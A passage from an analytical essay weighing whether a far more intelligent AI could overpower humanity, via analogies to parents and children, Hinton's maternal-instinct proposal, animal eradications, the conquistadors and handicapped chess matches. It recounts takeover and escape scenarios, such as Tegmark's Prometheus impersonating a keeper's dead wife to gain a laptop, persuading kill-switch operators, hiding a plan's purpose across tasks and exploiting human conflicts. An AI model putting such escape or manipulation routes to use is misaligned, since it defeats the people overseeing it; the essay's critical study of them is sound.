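| The child's dependence | He needs her to make dinner | No, it would depend on people for electricity and hardware |

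Only planning and knowledge come close to what we mean by intelligence, and adults know more partly because they have lived longer. Piper relies on these two, crediting parents with a massive advantage in "life experience and general planning ability". In her superglue story, the parent wins because she knows what glue does, and she would have solved the mystery just as quickly if she had been smaller than the child.

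In her other stories, the adults have advantages besides intelligence. The parents who compare notes by text have a phone and an ally. The ice-cream plot fails partly because the child doesn't understand doors, but also because her parents are strong enough to push one open. If the child locked her father in the garden shed with a good padlock, his better planning wouldn't help him much until somebody heard him shouting. Tegmark partly acknowledges this when he says his prisoner might escape by force, "especially if" five-year-olds had built the cell. A cell that competent builders had left behind would be much harder to escape, however foolish the guards were.

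Piper also makes an exception to her rule that children can't trick their parents, since they can take advantage of their parents' inattention. A toddler can get through the garden gate while his father is on the phone, however intelligent the father is. An AI that runs many copies of itself might not have this weakness, because it could assign one of them to keep watch.

### Changing one thing at a time

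To find out how much of the work intelligence does, we can take away the adult's other advantages one by one.

Suppose first that the adult can only telephone the children. She can't see them or use her strength or most of her tools, so she has to rely on what she knows and what she says. Sometimes that is enough. Emergency operators have talked young children through unlocking the front door for an ambulance crew. Hinton thinks it would be enough for an AI, too. According to *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he expects kill switches to fail because a much smarter AI could persuade whoever was in charge of the switch that using it would cut off the electricity and starve the world. As evidence that talk can get things done, Hinton cites the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which Donald Trump's supporters carried out while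 he stayed away.

That example doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, though, because Trump was the sitting president and was talking to people who already supported him. A stranger who made the same speech over the phone would have had less success. Intelligence helps a caller choose her words well, but even a three-year-old can lose interest and put down the phone. Adults can do better by agreeing in advance not to take the call. They are also harder to fool than three-year-olds, but an adult who does listen is a far more useful accomplice, because he can follow complicated instructions and drive a car.

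Now suppose the children control the adult's food and electricity. Harming them all on the first day would be suicidal, so she has to stay on good terms with them or find another supply before she needs it. Planning still helps her a great deal. She could secretly store food, teach one loyal child to grow vegetables, or make herself so useful that the children want to keep her alive. But however clever she is, the children could starve her by accident if they forgot to feed her for a couple of months. Similarly, an AI that depended on somebody else's computers might stop running because a finance department cancelled the contract.

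An adult facing a million small children couldn't watch them all, and her strength would hardly matter against so many. Spending one minute persuading each child would take her 694 days without sleep. Her best hope would be to organise them. If she recruited ten children, and each of those recruited ten more, and so on, the sixth round would bring in a million. But small children pass on messages badly, and hers would probably be garbled by the third round. They would be just as bad at organising against her. Her intelligence explains her advantage in coordination, which could be decisive if the children never coordinate among themselves. Adult humans coordinate much better than small children, sometimes across whole countries.

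An AI need not be outnumbered, either. According to Fox Business, Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that people can share only a few bits of information a second, while AI systems can share a trillion bits every time they update. In The Argument's comments, a reader of Piper's review imagined millions of digital Einsteins. Another reader doubted that a million Einsteins in a data centre would have more control over the world than the US administration at the time, whose members he did not consider the most intelligent people available. His doubt is reasonable if the Einsteins can only think and talk, but much less so if people have put them to work running banks, laboratories and factories.

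Giving the children written records may weaken the adult more than anything so far, because it reduces her advantage in experience. Her candy trick works on three-year-olds partly because nobody has tried it on them before. If last year's class had left a note saying that the candy stops after a week, this year's class would drive a harder bargain. A child with a good library could look up what superglue does to hands. Humanity has thousands of years of records about fraud, sieges, coups and prison breaks. An AI could read them too, so they wouldn't give us knowledge that it lacked. They would narrow the gap in knowledge, but the AI would keep whatever advantage it gained from understanding the records better and thinking of tricks that aren't in them. Tegmark emphasises the new tricks. All his prisoner's ways out succeed because her jailers haven't anticipated them.

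Finally, suppose that other adults protect the children, as they usually do. A childminder who wanted to harm the children would have to get past parents, colleagues, neighbours and the police, who are on average as clever as she is. Being cleverer than a five-year-old then does little to determine whether she succeeds. For humanity, the protectors would have to be other AI systems of similar ability, and we would have to be able to trust them. Cotra's eight-year-old has the same problem. He can ask the applicants to check one another's work, which does help, but he will still have trouble telling whether they are checking it honestly or have agreed to share the company.

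### Is the gap that large?

The analogy works only if a superintelligence would be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of small children. One reader in The Argument, a parent, objected that nothing in the comparison shows this. Her five-year-old can't trick her, but the child is much smarter than the family's cats and doesn't have a parent's kind of power over them. The mathematician Terence Tao is much smarter than almost everyone, and he doesn't have that power over other people either. The reader argued that gaps in intelligence of similar size don't always decide who wins, so anyone who makes the comparison needs a specific argument that AI and humans will be like parents and toddlers rather than toddlers and cats.

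Another reader gave the usual answer, that people are too close in intelligence for Tao to be a fair test. The parent replied that being a better planner is not the same as getting your way.

The answer deals with Tao but not with the cats. A five-year-old is much more intelligent than a cat, but the cat still gets away from her because it is quick, has claws and wants very little that she controls. Her mother does better. She is cleverer than her daughter, but she also has a tin of tuna, a cat carrier and a car to take the cat to the vet. So a large advantage in intelligence helps most when someone already has some means of using it.

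Piper makes only a conditional claim, that if an entity's planning and reasoning surpassed those of all humans by as much as hers surpass her five-year-old's, our plans would fail against it. That seems right to me, so long as the entity can act in the world. But we can't learn from watching parents and children whether anyone will build such an entity.

The gap between an AI and humanity may differ in kind, as well as in size, from the gap between an adult and a small child. A five-year-old is behind his mother in reading, arithmetic, patience and everything else. Andrew Ng, who used to head the research group Google Brain, thinks AI lacks the "massive amount of context" that people have from decades of conversation and experience, and he sees no plausible way for it to close this gap for many decades (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). If he is right,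 an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still lack much of the context they share, whereas an adult is ahead of a small child in both respects.

Brilliant foreigners can learn, though. In *Life 3.0* the imprisoned AI, Prometheus, impersonates the dead wife of Steve, one of its keepers. It lacks nearly all the context of their marriage, so it keeps his attention away from the gaps and learns from his reactions. Then it persuades him to connect her old laptop. Her emails and diaries give Prometheus the context, and the laptop also gives it a way out, like the prisoner's fishing rod. Tegmark invented this story, so it isn't evidence that the trick would work, but it does show why a lack of context might be a problem that an AI could solve rather than a permanent limit. Ng was also talking about the AI that people will work alongside in the coming decades, and his forecast is mostly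 a reason to doubt that a superintelligence is near.

Adults, unlike small children, can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Tegmark's kindergarten jailers have to ban power tools altogether because no explanation would help them tell a safe tool from a dangerous one. An adult who could never have designed a bridge can still watch a loaded lorry drive across it and hire a second engineer to inspect it. This makes us better jailers than kindergartners, but how much better depends on whether we can check the AI's plans in this way. A plan that looks harmless until its last step would be hard to check.

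### Who depends on whom

The usual analogy casts the AI as the adult and people as the children. Children rely on adults for food, shelter and protection, but an AI at first relies on people for power stations, chips and their willingness to leave it switched on. In this respect the analogy is backwards, and a critic could say that people are the parents.

Tegmark's version avoids the problem, because his adult is in a cell and the children have the keys. His answer is that the prisoner would get out. A different answer is that AI's dependence on people won't last. Companies want AI systems that can do any job an employee can do, and the more jobs they hand over, the more humanity will depend on AI. If an AI ran the electricity grid, it wouldn't need superhuman eloquence to persuade the man at the kill switch in Hinton's story, because it could truthfully tell him that turning it off would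 be a disaster.

An off switch also helps only if the people who control it will use it. Piper imagines security geniuses designing a perfect plan to keep a superintelligence on one server, with monitored channels and a power supply we can cut. She doubts that anyone would stick to it. She observes that the United States can't even stop its own advanced chips from reaching its main rival, and that people around the world paste code from AI systems into their own machines and run it unsupervised. Likewise, even if a kindergarten class could think of a brilliant plan to distract Mom, it wouldn't manage to carry it out.

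I find this persuasive as a prediction about carelessness, but it does little to support the claim that intelligence wins, because a careless jailer can lose even a dull prisoner. If people would be careless anyway, an AI might not need to be much more intelligent than us to escape, and the size of the gap would matter less than both sides of the argument suppose. People could also do something about the danger without becoming any cleverer. Tegmark lists some ordinary precautions that would have made it harder for his AI, Prometheus, to escape: keeping two people at the terminal at all times, recording everything, and allowing no sound or video. He still thinks Prometheus might win over a whole group by offering its members what they most wanted.

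An AI's dependence on people gives them real power at first, but they can keep that power only by refusing to hand over some work that the AI would do better. A parent has no such choice, because her child needs her less every year whether she wants that or not.

### Mothers and babies

On Andrew Marr's programme in January 2025, Hinton asked how many examples there are of more intelligent things being controlled by much less intelligent ones. At the Ai4 conference that August, he gave one, a baby controlling its mother.

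In his interview with Zhao, Hinton explained that evolution has strongly shaped mothers to respond to their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton wants developers to build something similar into AI, so that it cares more about us than about itself. Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code, but he expects it wouldn't want to remove its concern for us. Most mothers would refuse an offer to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the child.

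The proposal assumes the capacity claim is true. A mother is stronger and much cleverer than her baby, and the baby cannot stop her from doing anything. The baby is safe because of what she wants. As in his tiger cub analogy, Hinton hopes to shape what the AI wants, not what it can do. At Ai4 he contrasted a mother with an assistant, because you can fire an assistant.

"Control" also overstates what babies have. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it doesn't choose its food, its home or its name. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* describes a slide from a later talk in Toronto, according to which maternal AI would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". If such an AI ran the world and nobody could dismiss it, that would be a takeover, even if everyone was happy.

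Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, objects to this. She told Egan that Hinton was framing the problem the wrong way and that nobody should have to give up their dignity. She calls for AI that preserves human agency. She also describes AI as a tool, and a tool has no wishes to make maternal. Her objection is strong if engineers can keep powerful AI as a tool. Hinton thinks they can't, so their first disagreement is about what people will be able to build, not what would be good. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, told the same conference that he would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

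Other critics doubt that the mother is a good model. Rogelberg (2025), in *Tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*, reads the proposal as a call to give AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls it sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. She adds that critics have attacked maternal instinct itself as a myth that doesn't fit the varied ways people experience pregnancy, birth and care. If they are right, Hinton's only example is weaker than he thinks. Much of what keeps babies safe comes from fathers, grandparents, midwives and the law. Boran would focus on the equivalent of the law for AI, which is governance and accountability for the few companies that build it.

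Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. A machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it would behave when its incentives change. LeCun is more hopeful about the engineering. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he sees hard-coded goals as the AI equivalent of instincts. One of his examples is about a robot swinging its arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He also points out that parental instincts in humans and many other species extend beyond their own young, so they sometimes protect helpless creatures they might otherwise eat.

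An AI might protect people reliably without feeling anything, so Thagard's point about chemistry doesn't settle the matter. His worry about changing incentives is harder to answer. A rule about knives covers a danger an engineer can foresee, while a mother's concern for her child extends to dangers nobody has warned her about. Evolution produced that concern over a great many generations, because parents who neglected their young tended to leave fewer descendants. Developers would have to build it into an AI in far fewer attempts, and if the capacity claim is true, they might not survive a bad failure. Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to do this technically, and in Toronto he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

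He doesn't expect every AI to turn out well, either. He told Zhao that if one AI mother went rogue, other AI mothers would have to control her, because human oversight wouldn't be enough. The babies in his analogy therefore need enough powerful protectors who really care about them to defeat any who don't.

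## Animals and conquered peoples as evidence

Nobody has watched a million small children try to control an adult, so that comparison provides only limited evidence. But humans have fought other species and each other throughout history, and people who accept the capacity claim often cite the many conflicts that were very one-sided.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and ants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but gorillas' survival now depends on what people do, and Russell worries that we could end up depending on AI in the same way. He is right about the gorillas. Hunting, logging and disease have left both gorilla species critically endangered, but conservationists have helped the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes recover from about 250 in the early 1980s to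 about 600.

Writers use chimpanzees to argue that a modest difference in brains can lead to an enormous difference in power. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet humans can build submarines, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as stones for cracking nuts. A similar improvement over human intelligence might make as much difference again.

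The ant analogy comes from Stephen Hawking, who imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way. Hawking wanted to show that an AI could harm us without malice. The analogy is poor evidence that an AI could destroy us, because people can flood any single anthill but don't know how to get rid of ants. From 1957 the US government spent about two decades spraying the South with insecticide to get rid of the imported fire ant. The biologist E. O. Wilson called the campaign "the Vietnam of entomology", and the ants have since spread further.

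### Extinction by accident

IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that humans had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, or about 1% of known vertebrate species. Hardly anyone intended these extinctions, since farmers wanted the land and hunters wanted the meat.

People often caused extinctions without planning them or doing the killing themselves. According to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*, islands make up about 5 percent of the world's land but account for 75 percent of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500. Invasive species were a major cause of recent extinctions, and the most damaging ones on islands are cats and rats, which mostly arrived on people's ships.

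Advanced technology isn't necessary, either. A few thousand Polynesian settlers in New Zealand, who had no metal tools, hunted the moa to extinction within about two centuries. Moa were flightless birds, some taller than a person, that had never encountered humans before the settlers arrived.

A species can destroy others just by spreading and taking what it needs. This supports the argument that an AI wouldn't have to hate us to be dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would fare against victims who understood what was happening and fought back.

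### Eradication on purpose

The closest parallels to the capacity claim are cases where people tried to wipe something out. The best records come from islands where conservationists tried to remove rats, goats or cats to protect native wildlife. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* counts 1,550 such attempts on 998 islands since 1872. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded, 1,081 of 1,227 succeeded, or 88 percent. The other 12 percent failed even though the animals did not know that people were trying to eradicate them. Rats were the target in just over half of all attempts, and 95 percent of the successes against them relied on poison.

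Most of these islands are tiny. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites a finding that 78 percent of successful rodent eradications were on islands of less than 100 hectares. The islands are typically uninhabited, according to *The LAST Mile*, and elsewhere conservationists often can't use poison because it might kill other animals or because local people object. Larger campaigns sometimes work, though nobody has cleared a continent of rats. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* judges 12 out of 15 programmes successful, but in some areas, such as the parts of the Scottish Highlands cleared of mink, people have to keep working to stop the animals from coming back.

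Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case was in Somalia ten years later. The virus infected only humans and caused an obvious rash, and a good vaccine already existed. Polio has been much harder to eradicate, partly because most infected people have no symptoms and pass it on without knowing.

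Location greatly affects whether people can eliminate malaria mosquitoes. When an African species invaded north-eastern Brazil in the 1930s, thousands of workers went from house to house and pond to pond, and eliminated it there by the early 1940s. The same kind of mosquito is still common in Africa, where malaria kills over half a million people a year.

| Target | Numbers | Breeding | Range | Hiding places | Result |
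|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steller's sea cow | A few thousand at most | Slow | Two islands | None | Extinct within 30 years of its discovery |
| Passenger pigeon | Billions | Usually one egg at a time | Eastern North America | None, as it nested in vast colonies | Extinct in 1914 |
| Smallpox | Millions of cases a year | Fast | Much of the world | Few, because of the rash | Eradicated |
| Rats on small islands | Low enough to poison them all | Fast | One island | Burrows, but the rats come out for bait | Usually eradicated |
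| Malaria mosquitoes in Africa | Enormous | Very fast | Most of a continent | Countless pools and puddles | Still there |

Large numbers protect a species less than one might expect. There were once billions of passenger pigeons, but they went extinct after hunters began using the telegraph to learn where colonies were and trains to reach them. A species is much better protected if it breeds fast, has a wide range and has good places to hide, because a few survivors can replace all the dead. In 1950 Australia released a virus that killed most of its rabbits, but the survivors' descendants were more resistant, and rabbits are still a serious pest there.

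Humans breed slowly and mostly live in places that are easy to find, which would make us easier to destroy. But there are people on every continent, and unlike rats, we could work out that something was trying to kill us.

### Emus and cats

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski draws the opposite lesson from animals in *Superintelligence* (2016), a conference talk published on Idle Words. He imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking knew everything about feline psychology, he couldn't persuade an unwilling cat to go in. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would also start without a usable body and would have to get what it wanted by talking. Einstein could have tried grabbing the cat, but he would have been relying on his muscles, and the cat might have resisted fairly well.

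MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an internet connection is enough for an AI to trade shares, rent computers, make phone calls or pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and can follow an argument, so a stranger can persuade, hire or blackmail them by email.

This is a good answer about the cat, since Hawking would presumably have asked one of his assistants. But the assistant would have helped because it was his job and he saw no harm in it. He would have been much less willing to do something that threatened his own family. An AI could get around this by hiding the purpose of each task, so a lot depends on how well people can spot a harmful plan from their own small part in it.

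Cegłowski also mentions the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups, and the army gave up. The force was a major and two soldiers with two machine guns, against about 20,000 emus. Cegłowski exaggerates it into motorised units chasing the birds in pickup trucks with guns mounted on the back. The soldiers did mount a gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the birds and the ride was too bumpy for the gunner to fire. The major finally reported 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, figures that are suspect because they work out to exactly ten rounds per emu.

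People had more success against the emus after the machine guns failed. The government went back to paying a bounty for each dead bird, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up better fences. On smaller islands, people had already wiped out emus without machine guns. The emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island were extinct by the 1820s, and Tasmania's were gone by about 1865. The mainland emu survived because it had most of a continent to live in, and because the farmers wanted to save their wheat rather than exterminate the species.

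MIRI concludes from this kind of history that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. One of its examples is rats, which people used to fight with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. Another is a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, which could in principle drive a species to extinction. The trend is real but slow. People have been fighting rats for thousands of years, and almost a decade after MIRI wrote about the mosquitoes, malaria has not been eradicated. An AI might learn much faster than we did, but its opponents would be learning too, whereas the emus of 1934 could not study what went wrong in 1932.

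### Culture and cooperation

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in his essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans dominate other animals mainly because of culture built up over many generations and cooperation among large numbers of people, rather than individual intelligence. We can make submarines because millions of people each worked out or passed on a small part of what we need to know.

The deaths of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills in 1861 show how much culture matters. They ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived on fish and on a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless you prepare it properly. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brains as the Yandruwandha but lacked their local knowledge, and they died after eating nardoo without preparing it the same way.

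Cegłowski makes a similar argument on Idle Words using *Gilligan's Island*, an American comedy series whose castaways can't build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. He adds that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries before they could make microchips again.

If Vinding is right, the chimpanzee example is much less alarming. A difference in brains let our ancestors start accumulating culture, and culture produced most of our later advantage over chimpanzees. Vinding thinks this step, from no cumulative culture to some, can't happen again. A superintelligence would be joining a civilisation that already has cumulative culture.

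MIRI replies that culture and cooperation are just what AIs would be good at, since copies of an AI can share whatever one of them learns. It suggests imagining a server farm with a separate Einstein running on each computer.

MIRI illustrates this with a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. That makes 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of medical practice. Much of a human doctor's experience is lost when she retires, but a company can copy what its AI has learned as often as it likes.

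According to this reply, if humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, as Vinding argues, we should worry about anything that shares knowledge far better than we do. But a civilisation passes on more than knowledge. Intel's stranded designers would still know how a chip works, but they would lack the factory, the pure chemicals, the electricity and the thousands of suppliers. A rack of Einsteins would lack them too unless people provided them. The Einsteins might also help each other less than the people in a village of the same size would, because copies of one mind tend to overlook the same things.

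What humans did to other animals is therefore better evidence about a large population of AIs with access to industry than about a single highly intelligent AI.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Wars between human societies do not show how much a difference in species matters, because both sides have the same kind of brain. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society without an overwhelming advantage in either technology or cunning. It concludes that an AI might not need godlike powers to take over the world.

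Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, or 600 men and 16 horses according to *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a Macmillan history textbook. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his that had come to arrest him. He lost many of his men when the people of Tenochtitlan, the capital, drove him out, but he came back with allies and took the city in 1521.

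Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor he came in peace, captured him at their first meeting and ruled through him. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized several ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

Historians now doubt that a few Spaniards conquered Mexico by themselves. Kokotajlo himself puts about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors on Cortés's side in the final assault, so the Spaniards made up about one percent of the army. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books on the conquests and says it is misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated such large empires. One of the historians he reviews, Stefan Rinke, sees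 the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The people of Tlaxcala had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and found the foreigners useful.

Kokotajlo thinks that winning over allies was a large part of the Spaniards' skill, and that an AI might do the same by advising one group of humans in a conflict with another and ending up in charge of both. The Spaniards did later break their treaties and rule over the people who had helped them. But the Tlaxcalans already wanted to fight the Aztecs, so an AI with Cortés's diplomatic skill would also need people with armies who wanted its help. An AI could choose from many existing conflicts, though governments that know what happened to the Tlaxcalans might be warier of a strange ally.

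Disease also helped Cortés and Pizarro, though Albuquerque won without it. Another Macmillan chapter, *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, says smallpox contributed as much to the fall of Tenochtitlan as military resources and strategy did. The Incas were suffering an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. Kokotajlo argues that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had held their emperor captive and fled the city, and that it also killed Cortés's local allies.

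This disagreement is partly about how much an epidemic weakens a state. Suppose an empire outnumbers its invaders by 10,000 to one and then loses nine-tenths of its people. If it becomes only ten times weaker, the invaders still face odds of 1,000 to one, so disease can't be the main reason they won. But if the dead include the emperor, his heir and most of the generals, the survivors may no longer have a working state.

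Africa is a useful comparison because disease there hindered the Europeans instead of helping them. They had guns and forts on the African coast from the fifteenth century, but malaria killed them in large numbers. They conquered most of the interior only in the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine and far better guns. Until then, a modest lead in technology and a great deal of ambition weren't enough to conquer it.

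The weapons mattered, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough on their own. He doesn't believe that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did. The Incas also learned to deal with the new weapons. According to Dyck, they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. By the time the Incas had adapted, though, the Spaniards held the capital and had many local allies.

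Kokotajlo guesses that experience made the difference. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for a century. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders like these. Japan had more warning. When American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, Japanese leaders already knew what British guns had done to China. They built a modern army and navy, and fifty years later Japan defeated Russia.

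Experience didn't always save the Spaniards, either. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but some were spectacular. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that failed to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of the expedition's members are known to have survived. Pedro de Alvarado had fought beside Cortés and invaded Guatemala. As Dyck recounts, he then led a disastrous expedition across the snowbound Andes to seize the north of the Inca empire, but found that another Spaniard had got there first.

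Kokotajlo admits that no AI will have experience of taking over a world, but suggests that greater intelligence would "perhaps" make up for this. That may be so, since a very intelligent AI could learn a lot from the records of past conquests and might master conquest with fewer mistakes. But the conquistadors' victories don't show whether intelligence can substitute for experience, because there's no reason to think the conquistadors were more intelligent than the people they conquered.

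Other conquests leave the same gap. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites the Normans, who beat the English at Hastings in 1066 with a few thousand men and then reorganised landholding, law and the church to put their own people in power. It argues that a superintelligence could likewise turn a small initial base into lasting control. But William the Conqueror was already a duke, and he arrived with cavalry and a fleet. The English army had also just fought another invader in Yorkshire and marched most of the length of the country.

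### The cavalry of 1825

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of cavalry from 1825 losing to a modern army has parallels in real wars. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed about 12,000 opponents and lost fewer than 50 men. The better-armed side doesn't always win a battle. In 1879, about 20,000 Zulus, most carrying spears, destroyed a British force with rifles and cannon at Isandlwana. But Britain could send more soldiers and ammunition, and it won the war within six months.

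The soldiers of 1825 were about as intelligent as soldiers are today. A modern army would beat them because of two centuries of science and industry, and it would need that industry to keep fighting. A tank today can travel a few hundred kilometres before it needs refuelling, and nobody in 1825 could refuel it. If the modern army arrived without reserve supplies, the cavalry's best plan would be to stay out of range until the tanks ran out of fuel.

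A new AI would be more like a brilliant modern engineer who arrived in 1825 with no equipment. She would know that radio and antibiotics were possible, and if the right people listened to her, she might give one country an unbeatable army within her lifetime. But she would need mines, workshops and a patron, and a suspicious magistrate could lock her up in the meantime. An AI could think faster than she does and copy itself, so it might need much less time. But it would still have to turn its knowledge into weapons, and the battle in the example begins after that work is finished.

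Large advantages in technology and organisation often decide conflicts, but none of these cases shows the effect of intelligence alone. The soldiers who failed against the emus were no less intelligent than the bounty hunters who succeeded, and the result at Omdurman was lopsided even though neither side was smarter. Intelligence still matters, because only a species as intelligent as ours could have invented the machine gun. But that took about 300,000 years and the work of many people, and whether an AI would be in danger from us depends partly on how quickly it could invent something equivalent.

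## Games in which one side is far more skilled

Board games come much closer than wars or hunts to isolating the effect of intelligence. Both players start with the same pieces and follow the same rules, so most of the difference in results comes from skill. People have been measuring that difference for decades.

### What a rating lead is worth

Chess players measure skill with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A casual player might have a rating of 1,100, a master has about 2,200, and the best humans have a little over 2,800. If one player leads another by *d* points, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

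expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When the players are equal, *d* is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

The formula uses the players' ratings and not their moves, so a spectator who knows only the ratings can predict the result without being able to guess a single move. The Stockfish match in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an example. A much stronger player often has several good moves, and her choice among them changes the game a great deal but has little effect on who wins.

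Estimating the weaker player's chances takes some guesswork when the gap in skill is very large. In the 2023 essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1,100, calculates the odds of beating the chess program Stockfish 14, rated about 3,549. The Elo rating formula gives one chance in 1.3 million, but titotal thinks the real chance is lower, roughly the odds of stumbling on a bug in the program.

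### Playing without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players traditionally make a lopsided game interesting by having the stronger player start without one of their pieces. titotal's father, a strong tournament player, used to play titotal without his queen and often still won.

As an adult, titotal tried the same thing against Stockfish at full strength, and lost only one game in ten with an extra queen, by avoiding blunders and swapping pieces whenever possible. By the usual count of piece values, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a 30 percent advantage. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, the count becomes 27 against 18, a 50 percent advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less, and titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance in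 resources too large for intelligence to overcome, and that an AI caught early in a plot might face one.

That conclusion is probably right, but Stockfish was the wrong program for measuring how large the imbalance has to be. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. A player who is a queen down loses to such an opponent whatever she does, so Stockfish does little to favor moves that would confuse a human.

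The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have since built bots that specialise in playing with missing pieces. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that the volunteers trained the engine's neural network on games it started without a knight, against a program that imitates strong human play. The bots avoid trading pieces, keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. One opponent writes in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* that playing against Leela "feels like playing chess while tired".

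Marcogio9 reports the first match in the table below. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reports the others. He describes Hikaru Nakamura's matches in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), and the rest in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
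|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, rated 1,900 to 2,463 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
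| Two knights | Weaker players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, the fastest form of chess | Drawn match |

Nakamura won his first game with an extra knight and lost 13 of the next 15. Even so, he did better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4 percent in 80 earlier games. Xiong was the only player with a winning score in the queen-for-knight challenge, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed.

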